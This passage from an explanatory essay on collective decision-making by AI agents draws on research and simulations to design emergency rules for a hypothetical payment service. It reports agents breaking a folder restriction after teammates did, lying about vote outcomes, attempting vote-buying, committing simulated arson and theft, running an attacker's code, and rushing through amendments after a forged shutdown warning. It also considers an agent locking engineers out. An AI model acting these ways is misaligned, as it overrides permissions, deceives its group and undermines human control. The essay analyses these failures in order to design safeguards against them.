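By contrast, seeing teammates change their minds made the agent more likely to break the rule. In these runs, teammates first promised to obey the rule and later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same. In a separate series with its own baseline, the agent broke the rule in 44% of runs when no teammate changed its mind, 74% when four did and 98% when eight did.

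Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind looks like new information, whereas open persuasion is easy to recognise as pressure. This fits the agent's behaviour on the few occasions when it explained itself, because it mentioned an unverified message on the board that the restriction had been lifted. Eight teammates opening the folder may have made that message more believable. If so, the agent was drawing a conclusion about the rule, perhaps a mistaken one, as well as copying the others.

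These are a vendor's results from one scenario, and Check Point doesn't name the model. The researchers set the agent up to be undecided, so the effect may be smaller on one strongly inclined to obey. Still, the difference between 44% and 98% is large, and agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 also cited their peers' behaviour.

The experiment suggests that if one of the payment service's agents blocks a route without permission in an emergency and reports it on a shared channel, the others may start to treat the permission rules as optional. The company might not be able to tell why from the logs. In more than 400 violations after a teammate's change of mind, the agent never gave its teammates as a reason, and in about 90% of them it gave no explanation. The company would need to record which messages each agent had read before it acted. It should also enforce permissions in software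 that the agents can't change, so that an agent without trigger authority can't block a route.

### Testing whether agents vote tactically

An agent can also cast a misleading vote on purpose, and under ordinary voting rules this can sometimes get it a better result, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues test for this by comparing a model's ballot with the best ballot it could have cast. They give the model its own ranking of the options, the other four voters' ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking rule. A program then works out which option would win under each ballot the model could submit. The check is exact because five options allow only 120 rankings, or 32 sets of approvals.

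In the payment service's plurality vote, where ties go to the less drastic option, an agent that prefers C to B and B to A can stop A from winning by voting for B. No ballot can make C win, so either of the two rankings that start with B counts as a best ballot. An agent that picked one of the six possible rankings at random would choose a best ballot a third of the time.

The full test has 600 elections with three, four or five options. It covers plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and the Copeland method, which compares each pair of options by majority vote and gives a point for a win and half a point for a tie. A tactical ballot would help the model in only half of the elections, so the test can measure both whether a model finds these opportunities and whether it votes sincerely when there are none. This split doesn't show how common such opportunities are in practice.

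Models vote in each election under four different instructions: to vote sincerely, to get the best result they can, to remember that honesty matters in collective decisions, or to act as an expert in voting theory. The researchers predict that models will find tactical ballots more often when told to seek the best result than when asked to be sincere, and more often under plurality than under instant runoff.

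So far they have published only reference points for judging a model's score, which is the share of opportunities for tactical voting that it exploits. Always voting sincerely scores 0%, and always casting the best ballot scores 100%. Voting at random scores 22%, ranging from 13% under Borda to 30% under instant runoff, so a model that scored 25% might have little skill at tactical voting.

The test counts a "false manipulation" whenever a model submits anything other than its sincere ballot in an election where no tactical ballot would help. Under plurality, that includes a harmless ballot that keeps the sincere first choice but swaps two lower places, so a careless copying error would be counted as an attempt to cheat.

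The test also has only one tactical voter per election, but when several agents vote tactically, their changes can cancel out. In the payment example, suppose one agent that ranks the options C, B, A votes for B, while another that ranks them B, C, A votes for C. Either agent would have improved the result by switching alone, but when both switch, the totals stay the same and A, which both rank last, wins. Agents built on the same model might be especially prone to this because they are likely to think of the same tactic at the same time.

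If the agents vote at the same time without seeing each other's ballots, they can't copy a running total and have less information for planning a tactical vote, though they may still be able to guess enough about the other votes to try one. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a study in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information about the other voters. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, and instant runoff was comparatively hard.

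## Simulated societies in which agents vote on their own rules

In some simulations, unlike in most experiments on group decisions, agents have to live with what they decide and can change the rule they used to decide it. They vote repeatedly over days or weeks, and some of their votes determine what the rules are and who belongs to the group.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where ten agents live together for 15 days. The researchers work at Emergence AI, a New York company that develops AI agents. The town has more than 40 places to visit, follows New York's clock and weather, and gives the agents access to news and the internet. More than 120 tools let the agents walk around, send messages, keep diaries, publish blog posts and vote. The agents also have tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings, though the rules forbid all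 three.

An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and earns more by presenting its recent achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. An agent that gets too few votes can therefore die, unless another agent gives it credits or it steals some.

### How the town makes its rules

The agents start with a constitution of five articles, which they can amend. Any agent can submit a proposal at the town hall, and it passes once 70% of all agents support it. It fails once it can no longer reach 70%. The proposer counts as a supporter, so in a group of ten, a proposal needs six other supporters to pass and fails after four votes against. Because the threshold is a share of all agents and not of the votes cast, not voting hurts a proposal as much as voting against it. Article 2 makes voting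 a duty but sets no penalty for not voting.

Another AI agent, the Town Hall Administrator, carries out the proposals that pass. It isn't a resident of the town and acts only on residents' proposals. It can amend the constitution, register a new tool, and create or remove an agent. Akkil and colleagues describe changes of this kind as irreversible.

The founding articles contain no emergency procedure. Article 1 allows the agents to revise the constitution through "agent consensus or emergent necessity", but it requires every amendment to go through the town hall. An agent can cite necessity as a reason for a proposal, but the proposal still has to win the vote.

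### Five worlds, five voting records

The researchers ran five copies of the town, with the same roles and starting conditions. Four copies each used a single model for all ten agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed the four models. The number of successful crimes in each copy comes from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's web page about the study, and the other figures come from the paper.

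| World | Agents alive at the end | Voting record | Articles added | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | 0 |
| Gemini | 10 | Moderate number of votes, 55% to 85% in favour | 12 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | Most votes of any world, about 55% in favour | 15 | 352 |
| Grok | 0 | Few proposals, high approval | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes | 0 | 2 |

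The Grok agents all died within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents died within seven, mostly because they neglected things they needed to do to survive, such as recharging. They also submitted proposals that nobody voted on. The lack of votes probably reflects their trouble with the whole environment rather than a rejection of voting.

The mixed world added 15 articles but still came close to deadlock, partly because of the 70% threshold. Suppose the nine agents other than the proposer decide independently. If each has an 80% chance of supporting a typical proposal, about 91% of proposals pass. If that chance falls to 55%, only 36% pass. At that same 55%, a simple majority rule, under which the proposer needs five other votes, would pass 62% of proposals.

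The reason the mixed world's agents disagreed more is harder to establish. Agents running on models from different companies may favor different proposals, whereas ten agents running on the same model are likely to favor the same ones. But crime could also have caused disagreement, whatever models the group ran on. Two persistent arsonists, Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 crimes that the paper attributes to individual agents.

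Akkil and colleagues conclude more broadly that an agent's conduct depends on the agents around it. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% in the mixed world. An agent called Kade, running on Claude, committed no violations in the Claude world. In the mixed world, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and stole credits from it twice. The researchers call this "normative drift", meaning that agents absorb the norms around them. Provocation explains Kade's case at least as well, because no agent burned down its home in the Claude world.

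These comparisons rest on one reported run per world. The researchers ran each set-up several times and report that the general outcome was consistent but the numbers varied, though they don't say by how much. Some published numbers also conflict. The paper attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another, and it lists 237 crimes for the mixed world, while the company's web page lists 352.

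The models were also each company's cheaper versions, chosen because running ten agents for two weeks takes a lot of computing. Akkil and colleagues therefore decline to rank the models, but the news article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) calls Claude the safest in its headline.

The town's design also encourages trouble. The "conflict mediator" is instructed to manufacture conflict, and the "intel specialist" is told to take what it can. Every agent has a need for influence, which it can satisfy by getting a proposal accepted or by punching someone, though it is also told that violence is criminal. The researchers wanted moral dilemmas, so the crime figures don't predict how often agents would turn to violence or theft in an office that rewards neither.

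### Approval at 98%

Akkil and colleagues regard 55% to 85% of votes in favour as healthy. They see a lower share as gridlock and a higher one as "pro-forma approval", in which proposals meet hardly any opposition. By this standard the Claude agents gave pro-forma approval, although the researchers add that the large number of votes suggests real engagement. The agents were instructed to weigh pros and cons and not to vote for everything, but they approved a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents and a rule that public research claims must be testable.

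There are good reasons to suspect the approval came too easily. An accepted proposal restores its author's influence, so agents all benefit from approving each other's proposals. Ten copies of one model may also share a blind spot.

But a high approval rate can have innocent causes. Agents can comment on a proposal and its author can revise it, so they may settle their disagreements before they vote. The figure may also miss some dissent. The agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, which fits with voting ending as soon as the sixth supporter arrives. If supporters hurry to the town hall while doubters hesitate, the doubters never get to vote. (If agents vote in random order, stopping early doesn't distort the overall share.)

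Some agents may also have disagreed by not voting. Of the 332 votes, about 325 were in favour and 7 against. If those totals exclude the proposers' own votes, the votes in favour could have passed at most 54 of the 58 proposals, and the votes against could have defeated only one or two. In that case, at least a couple of proposals must have lapsed, stayed open or disappeared for some other reason. An approval rate that ignores abstentions can be high either because agents like every proposal or because they don't vote on the ones they dislike.

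The 55% to 85% range is the researchers' judgement, and their results don't show that groups within it govern themselves better. The Gemini agents' approval rate was in this healthy range, but they committed 683 crimes. Submitting plainly harmful proposals and counting how many pass would test for rubber-stamping more directly. If the Claude agents rejected those, their 98% approval of ordinary proposals would be much less worrying.

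The Claude world was harmonious, but it also had 18 confirmed cases, more than any other world, of an agent begging for credits by falsely claiming to have none. Akkil and colleagues point out that these cases came from only a few episodes, because the same lie told to five agents counted as five cases.

### Offers to buy votes

Experiments on tactical voting usually look for agents that misreport their preferences on the ballot. Agents that can talk and transfer money can also change how others vote. Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash search all 70,489 logged actions for dishonest conduct, then compared suspected cases with the records of votes and payments.

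Agents often tried to buy votes but almost never succeeded. In the Grok world alone, agents made about 25 explicit offers in only four days, as well as five offers to pay an agent for harming someone else. Across all five worlds, the researchers confirmed only two bought votes and no completed bribes.

Even those two cases are doubtful. The test for a bought vote required an explicit offer, a transfer of credits, and a vote by the recipient for the buyer's proposal. In the first case, Flora and Genome in the Grok world voted for each other's proposals, but no credits changed hands. In the second, an agent in the mixed world received credits for its vote, returned them and announced that "the Signal is not for sale". So the audit found no case in which an agent successfully bought a vote.

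This is only mildly reassuring. A promised payment can change a vote even if it is never made, and the audit would miss it because it looked for completed payments. The model that searched the logs also received at most 300 characters of detail for each action, so it may have missed subtler deals. Some of the lobbying was also instructed, since the "resource strategist" had been told to lobby agents before votes and to use its resources to build loyalty.

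Lies about vote results may be a bigger danger than attempts to buy votes. In the mixed world, Flora announced that a new Article 15 was in force, although the group had rejected it. Thirty-seven hours after another proposal failed, an agent that had voted on it claimed it had passed. In the payment service, an agent could block a route by falsely claiming that the others had approved the block. The software should therefore check the vote record before it carries out a decision, and ignore agents' claims about the result.

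### Voting to remove a member

The agents can remove one of their own by the same 70% vote as any other proposal. Emergence AI reports that one agent, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal after governance and Mira's relationships had broken down. In its diary, Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

In its account, the company doesn't name the world. It was probably the mixed one, because the Claude and Gemini worlds kept all ten agents, the GPT-5-mini agents never voted, and the Grok world lasted only days. If it was the mixed world, the other agents had an ordinary reason to want Mira out, since Mira was one of the two agents that committed most of the crimes.

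Tech Monitor reports that the company called this the first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to "self-terminate". The software recorded the vote, but the motive is much less certain. Mira's instructions gave it a personality, a diary and a place to record its deepest beliefs, and a language model playing such a character can easily write a dramatic farewell. The model wrote the diary entry and cast the vote while playing the same character, so the entry can't independently confirm why Mira voted as it did.

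Whether a removal needs the target's consent depends on how many agents are left. If the 70% threshold applies to living agents, a group of ten can expel a member with seven votes, and a group of four can do it with three if everyone but the target agrees. In a group of three, two votes make only 67%, so no agent can be expelled without voting for its own removal, and a dangerous agent can protect itself by staying away from the vote. Emergence AI doesn't report how many agents were alive when Mira voted, so it isn't clear whether the others could have removed Mira without its vote.

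For the seven payment agents, a 70% rule would require five votes. If an attacker took over two of them, the other five could still expel both, but only if they all agreed on which two. A group could instead bar the accused agent from voting on its own removal. That would make it easier to expel a hacked agent, but also easier for a faction to expel an honest critic. Expelling an honest critic is especially harmful if the vote can't be reversed. Suspending the accused agent would stop most of the damage and give the group time to find out whether it had made a mistake.

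The mixed world's survivors also supported a proposal to create a new member called Lux, and two of them published a letter welcoming it. They wrote that Lux would bring the group from three members to four, the smallest number that can tolerate one Byzantine member. The administrator marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The agents spent several days preparing for its arrival, apparently because nobody checked whether the decision had taken effect.

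### A vote on a false emergency

Emergence AI ran a second study in the summer of 2026, with newer models and planned attacks on the agents. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes eight towns that started on June 29, each again with ten agents. Seven each ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth used a mix of models. Barkley's *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (2026) reports seven towns rather than eight.

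The Bulgarian news article *Нова притеснителна симулация* reports that the town of Grok agents again ended on the fourth day because the agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. This makes the first Grok result look less like chance, but it could still be peculiar to how Grok responds to this particular town, which hadn't changed much.

On the fourth day, the researchers sent the agents messages linking to a website that promised free credits and had code for them to run. In the Gemini town, one agent identified the attack within minutes and the agents warned each other, but the town's money still went to accounts that the attacker had named. One agent used the code to raise its own balance, and three days later it burned down the bank because it believed this would create more money. The agent that had first identified the attack later used similar tricks to get credits from its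 neighbours.

The test most relevant to emergency decisions came on the tenth day. A forged circular that appeared to come from the town hall warned that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI projects, including the town and everyone in it. According to Qubit, every town reacted immediately without checking whether the warning was true.

The Gemini agents invented a parallel world where they could supposedly store copies of themselves, and agreed to move there together at 8 p.m. They passed a constitutional amendment 78 minutes after the circular arrived, and then passed five more. They also voted unanimously to dissolve the town's bank and adopted a law on "holographic preservation". The parallel world didn't exist, and they never tried to build it.

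These agents did vote, so this was not an emergency override. The speed of the vote doesn't prove that they shortened their usual procedure, because agents can read a proposal and vote on it in minutes. The Claude agents in the first study passed a dozen measures in a day. But these ten agents didn't check the facts. A proper vote did not protect them because they had all relied on the same forged message, like Dietrich and List's jurors, who shared the same misleading evidence.

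An emergency seems to leave no time for checking. Only the DeepSeek agents quickly established that no such law existed, and they took 2 hours and 45 minutes. A group working at the Gemini agents' pace would have changed its constitution in 78 minutes, almost an hour and a half before that check was complete. But if the threatened shutdown had been real and only an hour away, even 78 minutes would have been too slow.

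The correction also failed to spread. Over the next five days, the DeepSeek agents referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 from the agent that had published the correction. Its memory presumably still held the original warning alongside the correction, and nothing forced the group to revisit its beliefs. Announcing that an alarm was false may therefore not be enough for the payment service. The software would need to attach the correction to the original alarm and make any measure based on that alarm expire unless renewed.

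False information is more dangerous when the vote it affects can't be undone. Barkley reports that in one scenario, agents accepted false claims from other agents without checking them and voted to "kill" another agent. This could happen even under a fair voting rule. Requiring evidence from the logs before any vote to remove a member would help more than raising the threshold from 70% to 80%, because a shared false belief can easily produce a unanimous vote.

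The GPT-5.5 town took more care over where its evidence came from. On the thirteenth day, the researchers released a search tool that exposed the agents' private diaries, and told the agents that it came from a break-in. No agent in the town used it to read another agent's notes. One agent offered two credits to anyone who could prove that a neighbour had based a vote or decision on leaked material.

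Emergence AI concludes that agents' judgement isn't a reliable defence, and that software should stop them from running strangers' code or sending money to unknown accounts. The company sells businesses systems that work on this principle, so it has an interest in reporting dramatic failures and recommending this remedy. Qubit notes, however, that the data are public and others can check them. The recommendation also has support from outside these simulations, since Check Point's agent opened a forbidden folder after watching its teammates do the same.

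### Electing a leader every round

Emergence World has no leader, and its agents have to gather support for each new rule. Agents could instead elect one agent to set policy for a limited time. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AgentElect, a simulation in which agents share a resource they can use up.

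At the start of each cycle, four candidates write policies for managing the resource. The other agents elect one of them leader by plurality vote, and a random draw settles any tie. Every agent then privately decides how much to harvest. The leader, the only agent who sees the true figures at this point, reports on the harvest, and the group discusses it before the next cycle.

What remains after the harvest grows back by a random factor *ρ* between 1 and 3, up to a maximum *M*:

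next stock = min(*M*, *ρ* × remaining stock)

Suppose the stock starts at its maximum of 100 units and the agents take 50. If *ρ* is 2, the remaining 50 units grow to 100. If *ρ* is 1.2, they grow to only 60, and taking another 50 would leave 10. The simulation ends if the stock falls below a minimum, such as 5 units. Each agent gains by taking more, but if they all do so, the stock soon runs out.

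The candidates differ in how much they care about the group. An altruistic candidate puts the group's reward first even at its own expense, and a prosocial one also aims for a high group reward. An individualistic candidate looks after itself, and a competitive one wants to do well while the others do badly. The researchers compared groups that elected a leader with groups that had a fixed leader or none.

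Elected leadership raised the group's welfare, measured as its total harvest, by 55.4% and its survival time by 128.6%, averaged over several capable models. If both averages describe the same runs, groups with elected leaders lasted about 2.3 times as long but harvested only about 1.6 times as much, or roughly a third less per cycle. The larger total harvest would then come from taking less each cycle and lasting longer, which the simulation rewards.

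Voters most often chose candidates who cared about the group, so elections may help mainly by keeping selfish agents out of office. But a leader also brings a written plan, and any sensible plan might help agents that would otherwise each guess how much to take. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some groups a randomly chosen candidate's plan. If those groups survived almost as long as groups with elected leaders, having a plan would matter more than holding an election.

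Faulkner and colleagues cite a simulation by Slumbers and colleagues in which agents had to maintain a shared colony. The colony generally survived longer under less altruistic leaders. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that selfish leaders were better at pressuring the others to contribute. The best leader may depend on whether the group needs its members to show restraint or contribute.

AgentElect's software also doesn't enforce the winning policy, so an agent can vote for a strict limit and then ignore it. The longer survival times suggest that agents mostly held back anyway, but they don't show whether the agents complied because the group had chosen the policy or because the policy made sense. The difference matters in an emergency, when a leader may need others to follow an instruction they think is wrong.

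The payment service could similarly elect one agent each week with authority to block a route during an attack. The other six would have consented in advance, so nobody would have to organise a vote while money was being lost. The six would still depend on the leader for information. In AgentElect, leaders can lie about the harvest to hide their own overuse, and the other agents may discover this only when the true figures come out in a later cycle. They can then elect somebody else if the resource has not already run out.

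## Theories of who may act without the group's consent

Electing a leader leaves the group dependent on one agent's information. The payment service could instead let any of its seven agents block a route, so that an attack goes unanswered only if all seven miss it. But then the most alarmed agent can block a route even when the other six see no attack. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

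The curse can strike agents that are neither selfish nor biased. In the paper's model, *N* agents all want to act only if acting would do good overall. The action has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each agent's estimate is *V* plus an independent random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*, an agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one agent makes this mistake, and therefore acts, is

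*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the action's true value is −1. A single agent would take the action 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%, and with seven it is 70%. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to get further above it, and the highest estimate determines whether the action is taken when any agent may act alone.

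The same problem arises in reverse when any one member can block an action. In a Norse myth that the paper retells, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. Similarly, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that the other four support.

### False alarms among seven agents

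Suppose that each payment agent raises a false alarm in 5% of cases without an attack and detects 80% of attacks, and that the agents' errors are independent. The table shows how often the service would block the route under each possible rule.

| Agents that must agree | Quiet cases blocked | Real attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 4.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 99.5% |
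| 4 | 0.02% | 96.7% |
| 5 | Under 0.01% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Under 0.01% | 57.7% |
| 7 | Under 0.01% | 21.0% |

If any one agent may act alone, the service closes the route in almost a third of cases without an attack. Requiring three agents to agree prevents nearly all of these mistakes and still stops 99.5% of attacks. If every agent must agree, any one of them can block the closure, and the service misses about four attacks in five.

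The best number of votes to require also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 suspicious episodes are real attacks. If one agent's vote is enough, the service blocks the route about 309 times, 299 of them by mistake. If three votes are required, it makes about four mistaken blocks and catches nearly all ten attacks. Requiring a fourth would prevent almost all the remaining mistakes but let slightly more attacks through. On these figures, the fourth vote is worth requiring unless missing an attack does more than about 12 times as much harm as a mistaken block.

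These results depend on the agents making errors independently. If the seven agents always make the same errors, every threshold in the table gives 5% false blocks and 80% detection. If they copy one shared signal half the time, as in the earlier example, the three-agent rule blocks 2.7% of quiet cases and 89.8% of attacks. No threshold could then get false blocks below 2.5% or detection above 90%.

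Being able to reverse a block reduces the harm but doesn't remove the curse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that undoing mistakes uses resources, and that agents who disagree may waste more by repeatedly reversing each other's actions. If any payment agent may block the route and any other may reopen it, the route could open and close every few seconds, so the power to reopen it needs a threshold too.

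### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to offset the group's tendency to act too often. Agents who could each veto an action should likewise become less willing to veto it. Their paper describes three ways to achieve this.

The most obvious approach is to share information and discuss it. This takes time, and people who have seen the same facts often still disagree. Sharing can also be what the group disagrees about, as when scientists are deciding whether to reveal a dangerous discovery. The payment agents can share their logs quickly, but a forged entry would then reach all seven.

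An agent can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so it should ask how likely an attack would be if its alarm were the only one. An alarm from one of the payment agents is 16 times as likely during an attack as in a quiet case, and silence is 4.75 times as likely in a quiet case as during an attack. If attacks and quiet cases are equally common, one alarm and six silences put the odds at about 700 to 1 against an attack, so the lone agent should conclude that it is probably wrong.

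*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on an online forum, points out that if every agent reasons this way, nobody ever acts, so the others' silence no longer shows what they have seen. Each agent then has reason to trust its own alarm again, which makes the reasoning circular. The post draws on Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 model of jury voting to show that one stable solution is for agents to act on only some of their alarms, chosen at random. If attacks and quiet cases are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, each payment agent would act on 48% of its alarms. The group would then block 15.7% of quiet cases and 96.7% of attacks.

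That halves the false blocks, but the three-agent rule does much better on both measures. The post reaches the same general conclusion, that careful reasoning by isolated agents weakens the curse but a majority vote is far more accurate. It also cites evidence that people on experimental juries and companies in government auctions partly allow for this kind of effect, though this doesn't show whether language models do.

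Under Bostrom and colleagues' last remedy, agents keep their own opinions but defer when deciding whether to act. Even an arbitrary rule would help. If only the tallest person able to act may do so, the group is no more likely to act than that person alone. The payment service could let only the agent with the lowest serial number block the route. Its rates would then be that agent's 5% and 80%, which improves on 30.2% false blocks but makes no use of what the other six agents know.

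A better rule is to follow existing laws and institutions if they prevent the curse, or to call a majority vote and obey it. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the following February, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. If no vote is possible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an agent imagine one and act only if it expects a majority to support the action. A payment agent may be good at predicting how copies of itself would respond to its own evidence, but it would still have to guess what evidence they have seen.

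The group must also decide who gets to vote. Counting only those able to act is simple but can bias the result, since people who thought the action was a bad idea may never have prepared to take it. It also leaves out those who will bear the consequences. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of three agents favour an action that almost all of the millions affected by it oppose. They also see a case for excluding a voter that intends to act whatever the result, because its vote would influence the others without binding it.

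### Is the curse worth lifting?

History seems to count against the principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues accept that universal conformity might have done more harm than good in the past, but reply that people may remember successful rebels better than reckless ones. They also argue that if earlier societies were too obedient for other reasons, the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. The curse would still be a bias, and a society that wasn't too obedient would do better to correct it.

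*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, replies that people still conform out of reflex, loyalty to friends and fear of punishment, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. Its examples of valuable unilateral action include Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Petrov's case supports independent judgement but not a right to launch emergency action alone, because he stopped an alarm from going further.

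A reader's comment under the essay notes that if 90% of a population takes its opinions from one guru, an action the guru favours has majority support but only one independent judgement behind it. This problem is more serious for AI agents. The commenter advises, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." For the payment agents, that would mean recording their estimates separately before a vote and then obeying the result. This would preserve dissenting evidence without letting any one dissenter close the route.

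Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often already limit the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later tests are meant to catch dangers. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. Most of them fail, but society benefits from letting them try. Armstrong argues that the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies. He places future AI, but not the AI of 2016, in all three groups.

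His drug example suggests that the payment service should require more agents for some actions than for others. A lone agent can safely raise an alarm that others will check, much as the researcher can pass on a molecule. It might also be allowed to slow the route for a few seconds while the others vote. Deleting accounts or sending money abroad should require more agents, because no later step can catch a mistake.

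### A Roman model of emergency power

Requiring three agents works only if three agents can respond. A network fault might cut one agent off from the rest during an attack, or the attack might begin just after the group has voted to leave the route open. States face a similar problem when they must act before a parliament can meet. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides theorists of this problem into legalists, who want the law to provide constrained emergency powers, and extralegalists, who think that a serious enough crisis requires action outside the law. Both traditions concern people and governments, so each safeguard they propose needs checking before it is applied to software.

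*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes the best-known legal model, the dictatorship of the Roman Republic. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, appoint a dictator. The consuls sometimes chose him together and sometimes drew lots to decide which of them would choose, but neither could appoint himself. The dictator had vast military and police powers for at most six months, and his term could not be renewed. He depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war.

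About 90 men held the office over 300 years, and Ackerman reports that none stayed past the time limit. Sulla and Caesar later revived the title without the limit, which shows how much it had depended on people respecting it. The ban on self-appointment also gave the consuls a reason to resist false alarms, since declaring an emergency meant giving power to someone else.

A group of agents would need to separate the agent that declares an emergency from the one that acts. Suppose any payment agent can raise an alarm, but the software then picks one of the other six at random, and the route closes only if that agent has independently seen an attack. If the second agent simply trusted the first, it would add no check. With the earlier error rates, false blocks fall from 30.2% of quiet cases to 0.8%. However, the service then stops only 77% of attacks, because the route stays open whenever the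 chosen agent has missed the attack.

The time limit is easier to copy than the Roman incentive. The software can issue a permission that expires after five minutes and that the agent holding it can't renew. But an agent may not mind losing power the way a consul did. If all seven agents are copies of one model, the colleague that takes over may also make exactly the same decisions.

Ackerman thinks the Roman system would be odd in a modern state, because it would replace an experienced leader just when the country needed one. Replacement is less of a problem for agents, whose permissions can move from one to another almost instantly, but it still matters if one agent has specialist information. For example, sidelining the fraud specialist whenever it raises an alarm would make the group worse at responding to fraud.

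### Standing powers or temporary laws

The political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino based their typology of emergency powers on the difference between Rome's arrangement and the usual modern one. In their constitutional model, special powers exist in advance and take effect when somebody declares an emergency. In their legislative model, parliament responds to an emergency by passing a statute that gives the government temporary powers. Elem and Talmon use a similar division and cite the laws passed during the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of the legislative approach. They call the usual justification for the constitutional approach conservative, because the powers are meant to restore the ordinary order as soon as possible, not replace it.

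For the payment service, the constitutional model means giving an agent an emergency permission before anything goes wrong. The agent can then act immediately, but an attacker who takes it over gets the permission too. In the legislative model, the group votes on a temporary permission during the attack. No agent holds a dangerous permission between emergencies, but the agents must be able to reach each other and vote in time.

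Elem and Talmon also list limits that constitutions place on emergency action. Poland's framework, for instance, permits it only as a last resort, allows only powers spelled out in law, and requires measures to be proportionate and aimed at ending the threat. Software can enforce a list of permitted actions quite easily, but proportionality is harder to enforce because somebody has to compare the expected loss from the attack with the harm to honest customers, and agents may disagree about both.

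The French and German constitutions, which Ackerman compares, differ widely on what a leader may do in an emergency. Article 16 of the French constitution lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances require, and also decide whether the conditions for using it are met and how long the emergency lasts. Only Charles de Gaulle has used it, during an attempted military revolt in Algeria in 1961, and critics attacked him for keeping it in force for months after the revolt failed. In an emergency, Germany's constitution allows only narrow intrusions on basic rights, such as detention for up to four days without a judge, and forbids any interference with the work of the constitutional court.

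The German rule about the court has a direct counterpart in software. An agent with emergency powers should not be able to alter the logs, the vote records or the permissions of whoever will review its decision. Otherwise it could hide evidence that there was no emergency.

### Who decides that there is an emergency?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, thought such limits missed the central question of who decides whether the rules apply. He opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the claim that "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Rules are written for normal conditions and can't describe every possible crisis in advance, so somebody has to make that decision. In Schmitt's view, that person has ultimate power, whatever the constitution says.

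The claim is a useful test of an emergency rule for agents. If one agent may ignore the group's votes during an emergency and may also declare an emergency whenever it likes, the votes bind it only while it agrees to be bound. If engineers can cancel that agent's permissions at any moment, they hold the final power instead. If the agent can lock the engineers out, the company has lost control of its own service.

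Software could declare an emergency automatically, for example whenever losses exceed $5,000 a minute, but somebody would still have to set the threshold. An attacker could forge the loss figures, and a new kind of attack might do its damage without crossing the threshold. Elem and Talmon identify a recurring disagreement over whether anyone can detect an emergency from a threshold or whether recognising one requires a qualified institution.

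A system can divide an emergency decision among several parties even if no rule defines every emergency. In Rome, the Senate proposed declaring an emergency, a consul chose the dictator, and the dictator's term ended at a set time. Schmitt's argument therefore doesn't show that one person must make the whole decision. It also doesn't show that whoever is able to declare an exception has a right to. Ackerman wants to rescue emergency powers from Schmitt's influence and accuses him of using the idea to attack liberal democracy.

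### Making emergencies harder to continue

Ackerman made his own proposal in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argues that terrorists can kill huge numbers of people but can't replace the government of a stable democracy. In his view, the government must reassure a frightened public, and the long-term danger is that it will keep powers it took during the panic. He therefore wants emergency powers to be easy to start and increasingly hard to continue.

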